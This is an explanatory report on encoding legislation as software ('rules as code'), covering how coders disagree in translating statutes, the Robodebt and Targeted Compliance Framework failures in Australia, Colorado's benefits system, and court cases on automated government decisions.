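The researchers could not calculate an error rate with this method because they had no official code to compare line by line, but they did find choices that had escaped attention. The benefit form asks for an unborn child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it makes the calculation easier. The form also simplifies the claimant's family situation in a way that could confuse people. In a borderline case between two types of housing benefit, the outcome favours the claimant, perhaps unintentionally.

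*Rules, Computation and Politics*, a later article on the study, sorts such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". A programmer might make dozens of these small decisions in a week. They affect millions of claims, but no minister or legislator seems to have considered them.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some disagreements come from plain mistakes, like the belief that a student loan wipes out a fraud debt. The rest have seven main sources, ordered roughly from problems within a single phrase to problems that appear only when two laws interact.

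Ambiguous words, including open-textured terms such as "reasonable", are the most familiar source of disagreement. In the copyright experiment, one coder treated "research or study" as a single purpose and wrote one atom for it, while another wrote an atom for each word. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the finer version probably fits the law better. With the single atom, the user gets one question and may not realise that it covers two legal tests.

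Silent gaps arise when the text omits something the program needs. One of the French orders on housing benefits lacked a table of figures for the calculation. Anyone coding from the published text would have had to find the figures elsewhere or guess them. Another order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47. The researchers reported both problems, and the government corrected them in July 2022.

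Coders can also turn discretion into a fixed rule. Most US federal courts assess undue hardship by asking, among other things, whether a debtor could repay and still maintain a "minimal" standard of living. The other courts weigh all the circumstances. Both approaches let a judge assess the particular person. Five of the six law students in the bankruptcy experiment thought that code needed a firmer test, and many substituted the federal poverty line, then about $30,000 for a family of four. That rule is easy to compute but harsher than the law, since real judges have cancelled the loans of people above the poverty line and have accepted that a minimal standard of living may include a pet or a television.

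An encoding may use a proxy for missing data. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) encodes the Korean definition of a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax, finance and procurement benefits, and compares the program's answers with the status that 1,677 listed companies stated in 10,901 annual reports. The law adds together the revenue of affiliated firms, but Bae did not have all those figures, so the program used each group's consolidated accounts as an approximation. Its answers matched the companies' stated status 89.1% of the time, against 86.3% when it used the accounts of each company alone.

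Bae had no ownership data, so left out another test, which asks whether a firm is independent of a larger group. Among 333 reports from firms in officially designated business groups, the program classified 136 as coming from SMEs, while the companies themselves claimed that status in 12. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a proxy for people's income, with much worse consequences.

Dates and transitional clauses cause trouble because a new law rarely replaces the old one all at once. Korea changed its SME tests in 2015, but a clause at the end of the amending decree let existing SMEs keep their status until 31 March 2018. A coder who read only the main text of the decree would miss it. For the 2015–17 financial years, adding the clause raised the program's agreement with the company reports from 83–86% to 89–90%. In this example, the clause mattered more than keeping the revenue limits up to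 date, since applying the 2025 limits to all the earlier years barely changed the size test's accuracy.

Rounding applies to dates as well as money. US tax law gives a surviving spouse a larger exemption on the sale of a home "not later than 2 years after" the other spouse's death. If the death was on 29 February 2004, the deadline could be 28 February or 1 March 2006. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found that a standard Java library gives the earlier date and a common Unix tool the later one. A programmer's choice of language may therefore change a legal deadline, probably without the programmer knowing it. The housing benefit rules have the same problem with the ages of people born on 29 February.

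Finally, statutes borrow each other's terms and also use the same term for different things. Two of the teams in the bankruptcy experiment searched online for "undue hardship" and copied a definition from disability law, where the term concerns the burden on an employer. Another participant looked up "dependents" and found the tax definition, which bankruptcy law doesn't use. The US Code defines "child" several dozen times, so the shared library of legal terms that some advocates of encoding want would need to record which statute each definition applies to.

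These sources of disagreement need different remedies. A team can agree on its atoms in an afternoon, and software can now find many of the date problems. Monat and colleagues built an analyser that identifies calculations whose result depends on whether dates are rounded up or down, and describes the dates that cause the problem. But no tool can determine whether Parliament intended someone born on 29 February to turn 18 on 28 February or 1 March.

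### Digital distortions

A digital distortion occurs when expressing a rule as software changes what the rule does, though nobody with authority decided to change it. Similarly, a mapmaker cannot flatten a globe without distorting shapes, areas or distances, and has to choose which. Escher and colleagues found that the law students saw coding in much this way, as pressing something solid onto a flat surface, while the computer scientists thought they were moving the law to a new place with its shape intact.

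The two groups therefore wanted different remedies. The computer scientists expected any distortion to be a bug that testing would catch, while the law students saw distortions as departures from legal practice and wanted a person to check the result. The law students were right about this, because a tester who accepts the poverty line as the measure of undue hardship will not notice that one has been substituted for the other.

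An encoding can distort a statute and still produce the right answer. The French form may lead to the correct payment, but claimants must disclose the date of conception to get it. Copying the statute word for word does not prevent distortion either. Six of the nine teams without a law student asked users whether repayment would cause them "undue hardship". That is the exact phrase in the Code, but a debtor who answers the question is making a judgment that the law gives to a judge. Someone with a good claim might click "no" out of modesty and never learn that they had one.

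### Lawyers disagree too

Supporters of encoding can reply that people disagreed about these laws long before anyone coded them. On this view, the program only exposes an existing ambiguity, which is a benefit.

The Korean study supports them. The transitional clause does not make clear whether, after March 2018, a firm that was still too large received the ordinary three-year grace period for growing firms or lost its status at once. The answer affects 189 annual reports from 78 firms. In 130 of them the company's stated status fits the stricter reading, and in 59 it fits the more generous one. The split was nearly even before an audit corrected some of the data. Bae found no court decision or official guidance on the question. Companies had been answering it differently for years, but the disagreement became visible only through an encoding.

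The courts' two approaches to undue hardship and the errors in the French orders also show that officials don't always read clauses correctly, so it is a mistake to compare code with a legal system in which they do.

But the reply does not explain why the 13 bankruptcy tools failed. The courts agree on the point those tools got wrong, and the teams introduced the errors themselves. Escher and colleagues also cite earlier research in which coding something as simple as a speed limit produced diverging programs.

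Encoding also exposes an ambiguity only if the coder notices it. None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. The choices in the French software had been affecting claims for years before outsiders re-coded the rules. In both cases, the program made the ambiguity harder to see, because it gave a definite answer without showing that another was possible.

The disagreements may also lean in one direction. Judges who disagree about hardship vary both ways, some stricter and some more lenient, but the law students consistently made the test stricter when they tried to make it computable. One of them preferred the stricter court test because it was more specific. This evidence comes from only five teams and one phrase, and Escher and colleagues say the pattern needs more research. If the pattern held elsewhere, encoding would predictably make the law stricter.

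No one has yet tested whether coding a statute adds to the disagreement that already exists among lawyers or reduces it. To find out, researchers should give the same fifty cases to a group of lawyers working by hand and to several independently written programs, then compare how often the members of each group disagree among themselves.

### One reading for everyone

Even if coders disagreed no more than officials do, an official encoding would change the effect of the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 claims depend on a disputed clause that 70% of officials read one way and 30% the other. If officials decide the claims, about 700 claimants get one result and 300 get the other, whereas a single program that follows the majority reading gives all 1,000 the same result.

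This is often an improvement. The program prevents 300 mistakes if the majority is right and adds 300 if the majority is wrong, making 1,000 where the officials would have made 700. So it makes fewer mistakes on average whenever the majority is more likely to be right than wrong. It also treats like cases alike, which officials in different offices may not.

However, the variation between officials was useful. When two neighbours in the same position get different decisions, one of them has a reason to complain, and a tribunal may eventually settle the point. If a program treats them both the same way, they can still appeal, but they have to suspect the program's reading of the statute without a different decision to compare. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that code is always more specific and less flexible than the provision it implements, and so gives developers the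 power to build in their own interpretation.

The calculation does not apply to discretion, which is meant to give different people different results for reasons nobody listed in advance. Applying the most common result to everyone would abolish the power the law gave the official.

An encoding also depends on who interprets the statute. In French agencies, according to the Catala article by Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers first write a detailed specification that is supposed to spell out their interpretation. Programmers then work from the specification, often without looking at the statute, and must settle anything the specification leaves open. In the housing benefits study, officials told Merigoux and colleagues that the ministry rewrites a rule if the benefits agency says it cannot implement it. The limits of the software then become part of the law, and a later comparison of the software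 with the law would find no divergence.

A program can sometimes include more than one reading of a statute. For people born on 29 February, Monat and colleagues suggest calculating the housing benefit both ways and paying whichever amount is better for the claimant, which fits a general principle of French social security law. This is an attractive solution for leap-day birthdays because they are rare, so paying the higher amount costs little. It would be harder to justify for the Korean firms, because a company that keeps its SME status may compete with smaller ones for the same public contracts. It would not work for undue hardship, because there are no two fixed calculations to compare.

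## How does one coding error reach thousands of people?

A single program's wrong reading of the law has reached thousands of claimants in benefits systems in Australia and Colorado.

These systems are useful for tracing *error propagation*, the spread of one coding mistake to every case a system decides and to other systems that use its output. None of them was a rules-as-code project. They were ordinary administrative software that agencies ran for their own use, not published as official versions of the law, so they can't show whether an official encoding would contain more or fewer mistakes. They are also well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often benefits software goes wrong.

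### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It began as a pilot in 2015 and covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the public inquiry.

Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people reported while on benefits with the tax office's figures, which came from employers and usually covered a whole year. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit using that average.

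Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and spends the other 13 on a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, he can earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. He earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| For each fortnight on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
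|---|---|---|
| Income counted | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income above A$150 | A$0 | A$850 |
| Benefit withdrawn | A$0 | A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,525** |

The man reported everything correctly and received exactly the amount he was legally entitled to, but the system now bills him for 71% of it. Averaging also understates his income in the months when he was working, but he claimed nothing then, so that error does not reduce the debt.

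Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Suppose a woman is on the benefit all year and earns nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next, in a repeating pattern. If she never reports her earnings, she should repay A$75 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$975. But her average income is exactly A$150, so the system would find she owes nothing. The method works for people with steady earnings, but many people who move on and off benefits have irregular earnings.

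A person owes a debt only if the state paid them more than the law allowed. Averaging their income cannot establish this on its own, because it does not show what they earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and finds that it did not comply with the law.

A Human Services minute outlined the scheme in June 2014 and did not identify legislation as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice and was told in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. The government announced the scheme in its next budget.

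By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on it in 2017 but left out the doubts about its legality. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* recounts the commission's later finding that this omission gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy". Meanwhile, people who appealed were winning. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. Each decision dealt with one person's debt, and the system kept calculating new debts the same way. The government did not say it would stop raising debts on averages alone until November 2019.

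The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how such a poor method became government policy. She also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a robodebt class action settlement that The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) valued at A$1.2 billion. According to Murphy's judgment, about 433,000 people had unlawful debts, and the government had collected about A$751 million from them. He said that the scheme had caused hardship, distress and anxiety, and had driven some people to take their own lives. Most of the A$1.2 billion was refunds and cancelled debts. Settlement payments in 2022 came to only about A$112 million, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits.

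The class action's lawyers appealed in September 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a larger settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, which makes the average compensation A$3,800 each. The Department of Social Services expects the first payments before the end of 2026, according to its *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Robodebt was supposed to save money but has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

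Officials chose averaging for Robodebt and the software applied it as they intended, so it would be misleading to call the scheme a programmer's mistake. Publishing the code would probably not have stopped it, because critics and the tribunals already understood how the scheme worked. Automation mattered because it let the department raise debts without an official examining each one, and the commission identified the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm.

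### From "must" to "may"

A later Australian failure was closer to a coding error in the strict sense, because the software applied the law correctly until Parliament changed it. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Someone who does this repeatedly enters a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After a third, the payment is cancelled and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

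Until April 2022, the government "must" impose the penalty under the Act if a person in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no excuse also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a person's payment immediately when an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful. The system made 985 of them, affecting 964 people, before the employment department paused them in July 2024. An official was involved in every case, but the system gave officials no opportunity to exercise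 their discretion over whether to cancel, and they did not consider it separately.

In the Ombudsman's account, the two agencies missed the problem mostly because of assumptions. The employment department meant the amendment to bring the law into line with existing practice, so it expected no change to any process. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. Services Australia, which ran the cancellations, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. The employment department repeated that nothing would change, and the Ombudsman found no record of further questions.

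In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it. Draft advice arrived in March 2024, but the cancellations continued until July. If they came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 happened after the first warning. After the pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the Act.

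Some of the 964 people might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. By December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). This suggests roughly a third of the cancellations might have happened anyway, but the true share may be lower because the Ombudsman considered the department's approach to compensation unfair.

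This case gives supporters of rules as code a good argument. If the drafters had kept an executable version of the section beside the bill, somebody would have had to decide how the program should handle the word "may". But the policy staff believed the amendment changed nothing in practice, so a coder who followed their instructions might have left the program unchanged.

In April 2020 the department's IT staff found another fault in the framework's software, a bug that kept people in the penalty zone too long and affected an estimated 1,165 jobseekers. The Saturday Paper reported that the department did not try to fix it until October 2023, after more than 3,400 wrongly applied penalties, and that the repair caused a new error of the same kind. The newspaper also reported that ten people died after wrongly losing their payments, though nobody has established whether the cancellations contributed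 to their deaths.

Another fault may have affected far more people. By law, jobseekers whose payments are on hold have four weeks to get back in touch before their payments can be cancelled. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* says that an IT problem generally caused these cancellations to happen too early, and offers compensation for decisions from December 2020 onwards. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports more than 80,000 such cancellations in a single year before the pause. It is unclear how many of those people would have got in touch in time if they had been given the full four weeks.

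The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations restarted these four-week cancellations on 26 October 2026, over the objections of the Antipoverty Centre and other groups. Duggan, who heads the department, writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for repeated failures should return in the first quarter of 2027. Duggan says they will stay paused until the necessary safeguards are in place, and the government has promised that humans will be involved in key parts of the decisions. The 2022 Act that introduced "may" also required the department to set rules protecting people who use its digital services. In October 2026 the department was still considering feedback on a draft of those rules.

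### Colorado's 900 rules

Both Australian schemes had a small number of identifiable faults, whereas Colorado's Benefits Management System had hundreds at once. The system, launched in 2004, decides who qualifies for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food assistance and other programmes. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law imposed. By Citron's account, the system had produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and payment amounts.

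The number of wrong rules is a poor measure of harm. A mistake in the rules for a rare illness might affect ten people a year, while one in the definition of income could affect nearly every applicant. Citron's figure does show that the translation failed repeatedly, as the bankruptcy experiment would suggest.

Programmers were not responsible for every error. Colorado repaid US$9.4 million to the federal government in 2008 for mistakes in processing food assistance, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The centre also describes county workers who had to go through as many as 80 screens for a moderately complex application and copy information between them by hand. It is unclear how much of the repayment was due to incorrect rules and how much to workers' copying mistakes.

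Some of the problems have lasted two decades. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) argues that the system's programming still causes people to lose Medicaid wrongly. When states resumed checking whether people still qualified after the pandemic, many in Colorado lost their cover because the system did not recognise that they had already submitted their documents. The centre campaigns for changes to the system, so it has reason to stress the failures, but it also cites a 2023 audit, which found that more than 85% of people denied benefits for not supplying information had never been told what was missing.

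### From a wrong rule to mass harm

The error first multiplies because a program treats the same facts the same way every time. An official who misreads one payslip may read the next correctly, but a program that wrongly averages income repeats the mistake in every fortnight for everyone whose earnings vary. In the example, one wrong rule gives the man 13 false debts. The harm is unevenly spread because it falls on people whose circumstances trigger the mistake. Indigenous Australians were 46% of the people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled under the compliance framework, but about 16% of those using the employment service. Staff who tested the system by imagining someone with a steady job and a fixed address would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

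Other decisions then rely on the result. The 2020 bug in the compliance framework changed only how long people stayed in the penalty zone, but the penalty for the next missed appointment depended on the zone, so one wrong status could cause several wrong penalties. The figures in The Saturday Paper work out to between two and three per person. Robodebt started with reused data. The tax office had collected annual figures for annual tax, and the welfare department used them to calculate fortnightly benefits. Even compensation can affect later calculations, so the Australian government has had to exempt Robodebt compensation from income tests and debt recovery, which could otherwise have reduced recipients' benefits.

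When a law is amended, code that was correct can become wrong without anybody touching it, as happened when "must" became "may". Repairing the code can also introduce a new fault. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the compliance framework's software to establish whether the coded rules "could be clearly traced back to the law", as the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations put it in its *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Deloitte found that the system's logic did not match the policy or Parliament's intention. It blamed some of the harm to jobseekers on old design flaws and the unexpected effects of successive changes.

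A wrong rule usually produces no error message, so the system keeps sending letters and stopping payments on schedule. The employment department tested its software, but against its own business rules, which contained the same mistake. Services Australia had a quality check that looked for decisions without support in legislation. The Ombudsman thought this check was unlikely to have caught the cancellations, because the agency assumed they were lawful.

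Overall accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem either. The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reports that Services Australia paid out A$124.7 billion in welfare in 2021–22 and has targets for the accuracy of those payments. By December 2025 the agency had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 of the people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled, an average of A$1,445 each. These people were living below the poverty line, but the total repaid was less than a thousandth of one per cent of the welfare paid in 2021–22.

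The error can then last for years because the people it affects have to disprove it. People who received a Robodebt letter might have to account for wages from five years earlier. Those who no longer had their payslips, or whose employer had closed, could not easily show that the income average was wrong. In Colorado, nobody told people which document was missing, so they could not send it.

If one person in a hundred appeals, 1,000 identical errors will produce about ten appeals, and several may succeed. Those successes will look like unrelated mistakes unless someone notices that they have the same cause, and the error will continue unless that person has the authority to change the program. In the Robodebt scheme, the department lost tribunal cases for the same reason for years and kept using the method.

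The burden can continue after the government admits the mistake. The Ombudsman criticised the employment department for making jobseekers search for old records to support further compensation claims when the department was at fault. Under the department's newer compensation scheme, a written statement is usually enough to recover the lost benefit, but people must provide evidence for other losses above A$250. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told Robodebt victims to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their right to a payment. The 125,000 who registered are about 29% of the 433,000 people in Murphy's judgment.

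### Would caseworkers have done better?

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that caseworkers also misread rules and lose documents, and that one caseworker's minor carelessness does not lead to a royal commission. Caseworkers' mistakes are harder to count because each has its own cause.

The Australian evidence partly supports this. In the compliance framework, staff at private employment agencies decide whether a jobseeker has missed an obligation without a valid reason. The Ombudsman found that government reviewers overturned a high proportion of those decisions. Services Australia concluded that many jobseekers heading for the penalty zone had never been able to meet the requirements the agencies set. These human judgments would have harmed people even if the software had been perfect.

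Comparable error rates for people and software would help to settle the argument, but there do not seem to be any. Welfare agencies publish accuracy figures for whole programmes, in which people enter the facts and software applies the rules, so the figures do not separate human errors from software errors. A fair comparison would also need similar cases, because agencies tend to automate the easy ones and leave the difficult ones to staff.

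The case for automation depends heavily on how quickly somebody finds and removes a bad rule. Suppose caseworkers get 5% of 100,000 claims wrong each year, which adds up to 50,000 mistakes over ten years. A program usually gets 1% wrong, but once a decade a bad rule causes mistakes in another 10% of claims for two years. The program would make 30,000 mistakes over the same ten years. If the bad rule lasted five years instead of two, the program would make 60,000 mistakes, more than the caseworkers.

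Software errors should be easier to correct than human ones, because a single change to the code can fix every future decision, whereas retraining thousands of caseworkers takes months and may not work. A program's records can also identify the people it has already harmed. The employment department could list all 985 unlawful cancellations, which would have been impossible if officials had each misunderstood the law differently.

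Agencies have been slow to use that advantage. Robodebt continued for about three years after the heavy criticism of 2016. The penalty-zone bug went unfixed for more than three years, and the unlawful cancellations continued for almost ten months after the lawyers' warning. Difficulty in finding the affected cases caused none of these delays. A pause would have stopped the harm while the lawyers and programmers worked out a permanent fix, as one eventually did in July 2024.

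Paying people back is slower still, because each person has to be refunded separately. Services Australia has identified about 44,000 people who may have repaid more than they owed on their welfare debts. SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing* reports that the agency had refunded 338 of them, and that around 2,700 had died before anyone identified the problem.

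## Who is answerable when the code departs from the statute?

The Act, not the software, determined what Services Australia owed jobseekers, so the agency had to repay those it had unlawfully cut off. The software had no legal standing, but an official encoding might, and its status would help determine who loses money when the encoding is wrong.

### Four legal positions

An encoding could have no legal force, serve as official guidance, have the same authority as the statute's text, or be the law itself. Suppose an official program for the rates rebate underpaid the retired couple by using the wrong threshold and overpaid a family by ignoring its in-work tax credits.

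| Status of the code | Couple offered $311.25 instead of $830 | Family overpaid by $250 |
|---|---|---|
| No legal force | Can claim the other $518.75 | May have to repay |
| Official guidance | Can claim the other $518.75 | May have to repay, with a better case for leniency |
| Equal authority with the text | Depends on how a court reconciles the two | Depends on how a court reconciles the two |
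| The law itself | Entitled to $311.25 | Keeps the money |

Private encodings and demonstrations, such as the GovCMS vaccination websites, have no legal force. CRLP proposes giving a drafting office's code slightly more standing, as official explanatory material. A department would then add its own reading of the law, a regulator its guidance, and a bank its business rules. CRLP predicts that each added layer would be more vulnerable to challenge in court. If the bank's program wrongly turned a customer away, the mistake could be in any of the four layers.

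The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) proposes state-authorised code that public authorities, courts and AI systems would share. The text of the law would stay legally binding, and the OECD says the code would not affect its interpretation. That is hard to believe, because even though a judge could disagree with the official program, a reading that every agency already applies will tend to look like the normal one.

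In *Legislation as Code*, a 2021 New Zealand study, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes concluded that Parliament should not enact legislation in code, because this would undermine the courts and give the executive too much power (New Zealand Law Foundation, *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future*, 2021). Judges interpret words by their context and purpose, but a program leaves them little to interpret except what it does. Few members of parliament could check the code, so the departments that wrote it would in effect be writing the law.

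The three were open to encoding. They recommended redrafting New Zealand's main planning statute with a mixed team like the one that worked on the rates rebate, as long as the code stayed subordinate to the written law. They noted that the country's statutes already let some agencies make decisions with "automated electronic systems", and asked Parliament to say how to assess whether such a system is reliable. They wanted the assessment to cover the system's interpretation of the law, which is important because a program can reliably apply the wrong rule.

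Few people openly advocate giving code and statute equal authority, but bilingual legislation offers a precedent. Canada's federal statutes have equal force in English and French, and when the two seem to differ, judges look for a meaning that both can support. Applied to code, this approach would usually favour the program. If the English could mean two things and the program does one of them, that one is the shared meaning. The coder's choice about a child in shared care would then become law without anyone having debated it. If the two versions flatly contradicted each other, as $311.25 and $830 do, they would share no meaning and the court would have to rely on Parliament's purpose.

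A minority of supporters would make code the law itself. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf consider both writing new legislation as authoritative code and converting existing statutes into it, with a section of Australia's *Crimes Act 1914* as an example. A court would then need a way to interpret the code. For contracts written partly in code, the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed in *Smart legal contracts* (2021) that a judge should ask what a coded term would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who understands code. That test may suit two companies that chose to write their contract in code, but the retired couple made no such choice and would need an expert witness to find out what the law was.

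If the code is the law, it cannot diverge from the law. One benefit is that everybody who runs the program learns exactly what they are entitled to. But a bug is also legally binding until the legislature amends it, so the couple have no error to appeal against.

Some critics fear that encoding legislation will displace practical reasoning and judgment. Crawford (2025) replies in *Rules as code, the rule of law, and the problem of complex legislation* that legislation is already so complex and prescriptive that few people can engage with it in the way those critics imagine. This is a good reason to publish code that helps people find their way through a statute, but not to make the code binding, because people who cannot follow the statute cannot check the program either.

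Even code without legal force can have immediate practical effects. Hildebrandt's *Code-driven Law* applies that term to any legal norm that a legislator or public authority puts into code, and observes that such code can execute itself. Benefits software can stop a payment overnight, and the claimant may then spend months getting a tribunal to enforce the statute.

### When people rely on the wrong answer

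The family in the table did nothing wrong by relying on the government's program. Courts have often been unsympathetic to people in that position, and a 1990 US case closely resembles what would happen if nobody updated an official encoding.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. Staff told him the old rule, which Congress had changed, and gave him an outdated official document that confirmed it. He kept within the old limit but lost six months' pension, about US$4,000. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, because officials cannot spend public money in ways that Congress has not authorised. English courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, but generally not if keeping it would mean breaking a statute.

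A legislature could change this by promising that nobody who follows the official code in good faith will have to repay money or face a penalty. The state would then bear the cost of its mistakes and have a reason to keep the code current. The couple would need a different protection, because people to whom the program offers too little may never learn that they can claim more.

### What courts have ordered

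Several of the leading cases concern programs that agencies used to apply the law, but none concerns an official encoding. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, writes that courts are only starting to apply public law principles to automated government, through the first judicial reviews, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed US$19,910. He protested in time, but the following June the agency took his tax refund. It cleared him three weeks after he filed a class action. Teddy Broe's supposed debt grew to more than US$8,000. He missed the notices about it because the agency had sent them to an online account that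 he stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency eventually accepted that it had been wrong about both men and returned what it had taken.

The dispute was over whether they could also claim damages. By four votes to three, the court held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch the job of enforcing the right or an adequate remedy already exists. Neither exception applied to people who said the state had taken their property without a fair process. The court also held that the state is liable for its agents' violations whether or not they were following official policy. This helps people harmed by software, who would otherwise have to work out whether a policy, an official or a programmer had caused the harm.

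Justice Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages. Under the majority's test, Michigan's legislature keeps some control because it can provide an adequate remedy of its own. It had not done so, which left the matter to the courts, and almost seven years passed between the first complaint and the ruling that the case could proceed. At that stage the judges had to assume that the allegations were true, so they did not decide whether MiDAS was unlawful. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of workers who could now sue at about 40,000. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October. Six months is a short time to discover what a program has done, and a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had already lost his claim because he missed a six-month deadline.

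In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee examined the automated system that the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, has used since 2019 to decide who qualifies. According to the court, the system put a disabled man, Michael Hill, in the wrong category when it imported his records. It then disregarded too little of his income, calculated that his income was too high, and began to end his cover. It also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family because both had the same case number in an older system. TennCare's letters went to the wrong address, nobody answered them, and Davis and her five children lost their cover. She could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

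If-then rules also generated the notices that ended people's cover. In every notice, TennCare stated that it had considered the person for "different kinds of coverage", but because of programming errors it had not consistently done so. The court found this misleading. It also found that TennCare had broken the law by citing 95 pages of regulations to justify its decisions.

TennCare's director argued that the design of TEDS, the eligibility system, covered every category of eligibility, and that the mistakes came from bad data, staff errors and other defects. Judge Crenshaw rejected the distinction and treated the system's errors as TennCare's own: "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers".

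People filed 88,604 appeals on time between March 2019 and October 2022, and TennCare resolved 84% of them in the person's favour without a hearing. Some of these people may simply have sent in a missing document, so 84% is not an error rate. But when an agency decides so many appeals in people's favour, somebody should be looking for a common cause. Yet until April 2023, TennCare did not properly load the data that identified two of the affected groups.

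The plaintiffs wanted the court to stop the terminations and restore people's cover until TennCare could check their eligibility properly. They did not ask for damages. The August 2024 ruling decided only that TennCare was liable, and did not by itself restore anyone's cover. The next month the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024) confirmed that the ruling was not a final judgment and that nobody could appeal until mediation had succeeded or failed.

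In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England considered a program that applied its regulations correctly. The program calculated Universal Credit, a monthly benefit. Working parents could earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before the benefit fell by 63p for each further pound. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers were paid around the end of each month, close to the date when one monthly assessment period ended and the next began. If payday fell on a weekend, the employer paid early, and the software counted two months' wages in one assessment period and none in the next.

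This made their income erratic and also cost them money. Suppose a parent earns £1,000 a month, has a work allowance of £198 and would get £1,500 in benefit if she had no earnings.

| | Wages counted normally | Two wages counted together |
|---|---|---|
| First month's benefit | £994.74 | £364.74 |
| Second month's benefit | £994.74 | £1,500.00 |
| **Total** | **£1,989.48** | **£1,864.74** |

She loses £124.74 because a month without wages wastes that month's allowance. Johnson was losing about £500 a year.

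The High Court had decided that the department misread its regulations. The Court of Appeal found that the regulations did require this result, but held that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved. The department had objected that an exception would undermine an automated system, and the court did not accept this as a sufficient excuse. It declared the method unlawful for people in the women's position, and in November 2020 the government amended the regulations so that officials could move a wage into another month.

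In this case, comparing the code with the regulations would have revealed no divergence. Supporters of testing draft laws could reasonably cite it as support, because testing the rules on one imaginary employee over a year's calendar would have revealed the fault before it cost anyone money.

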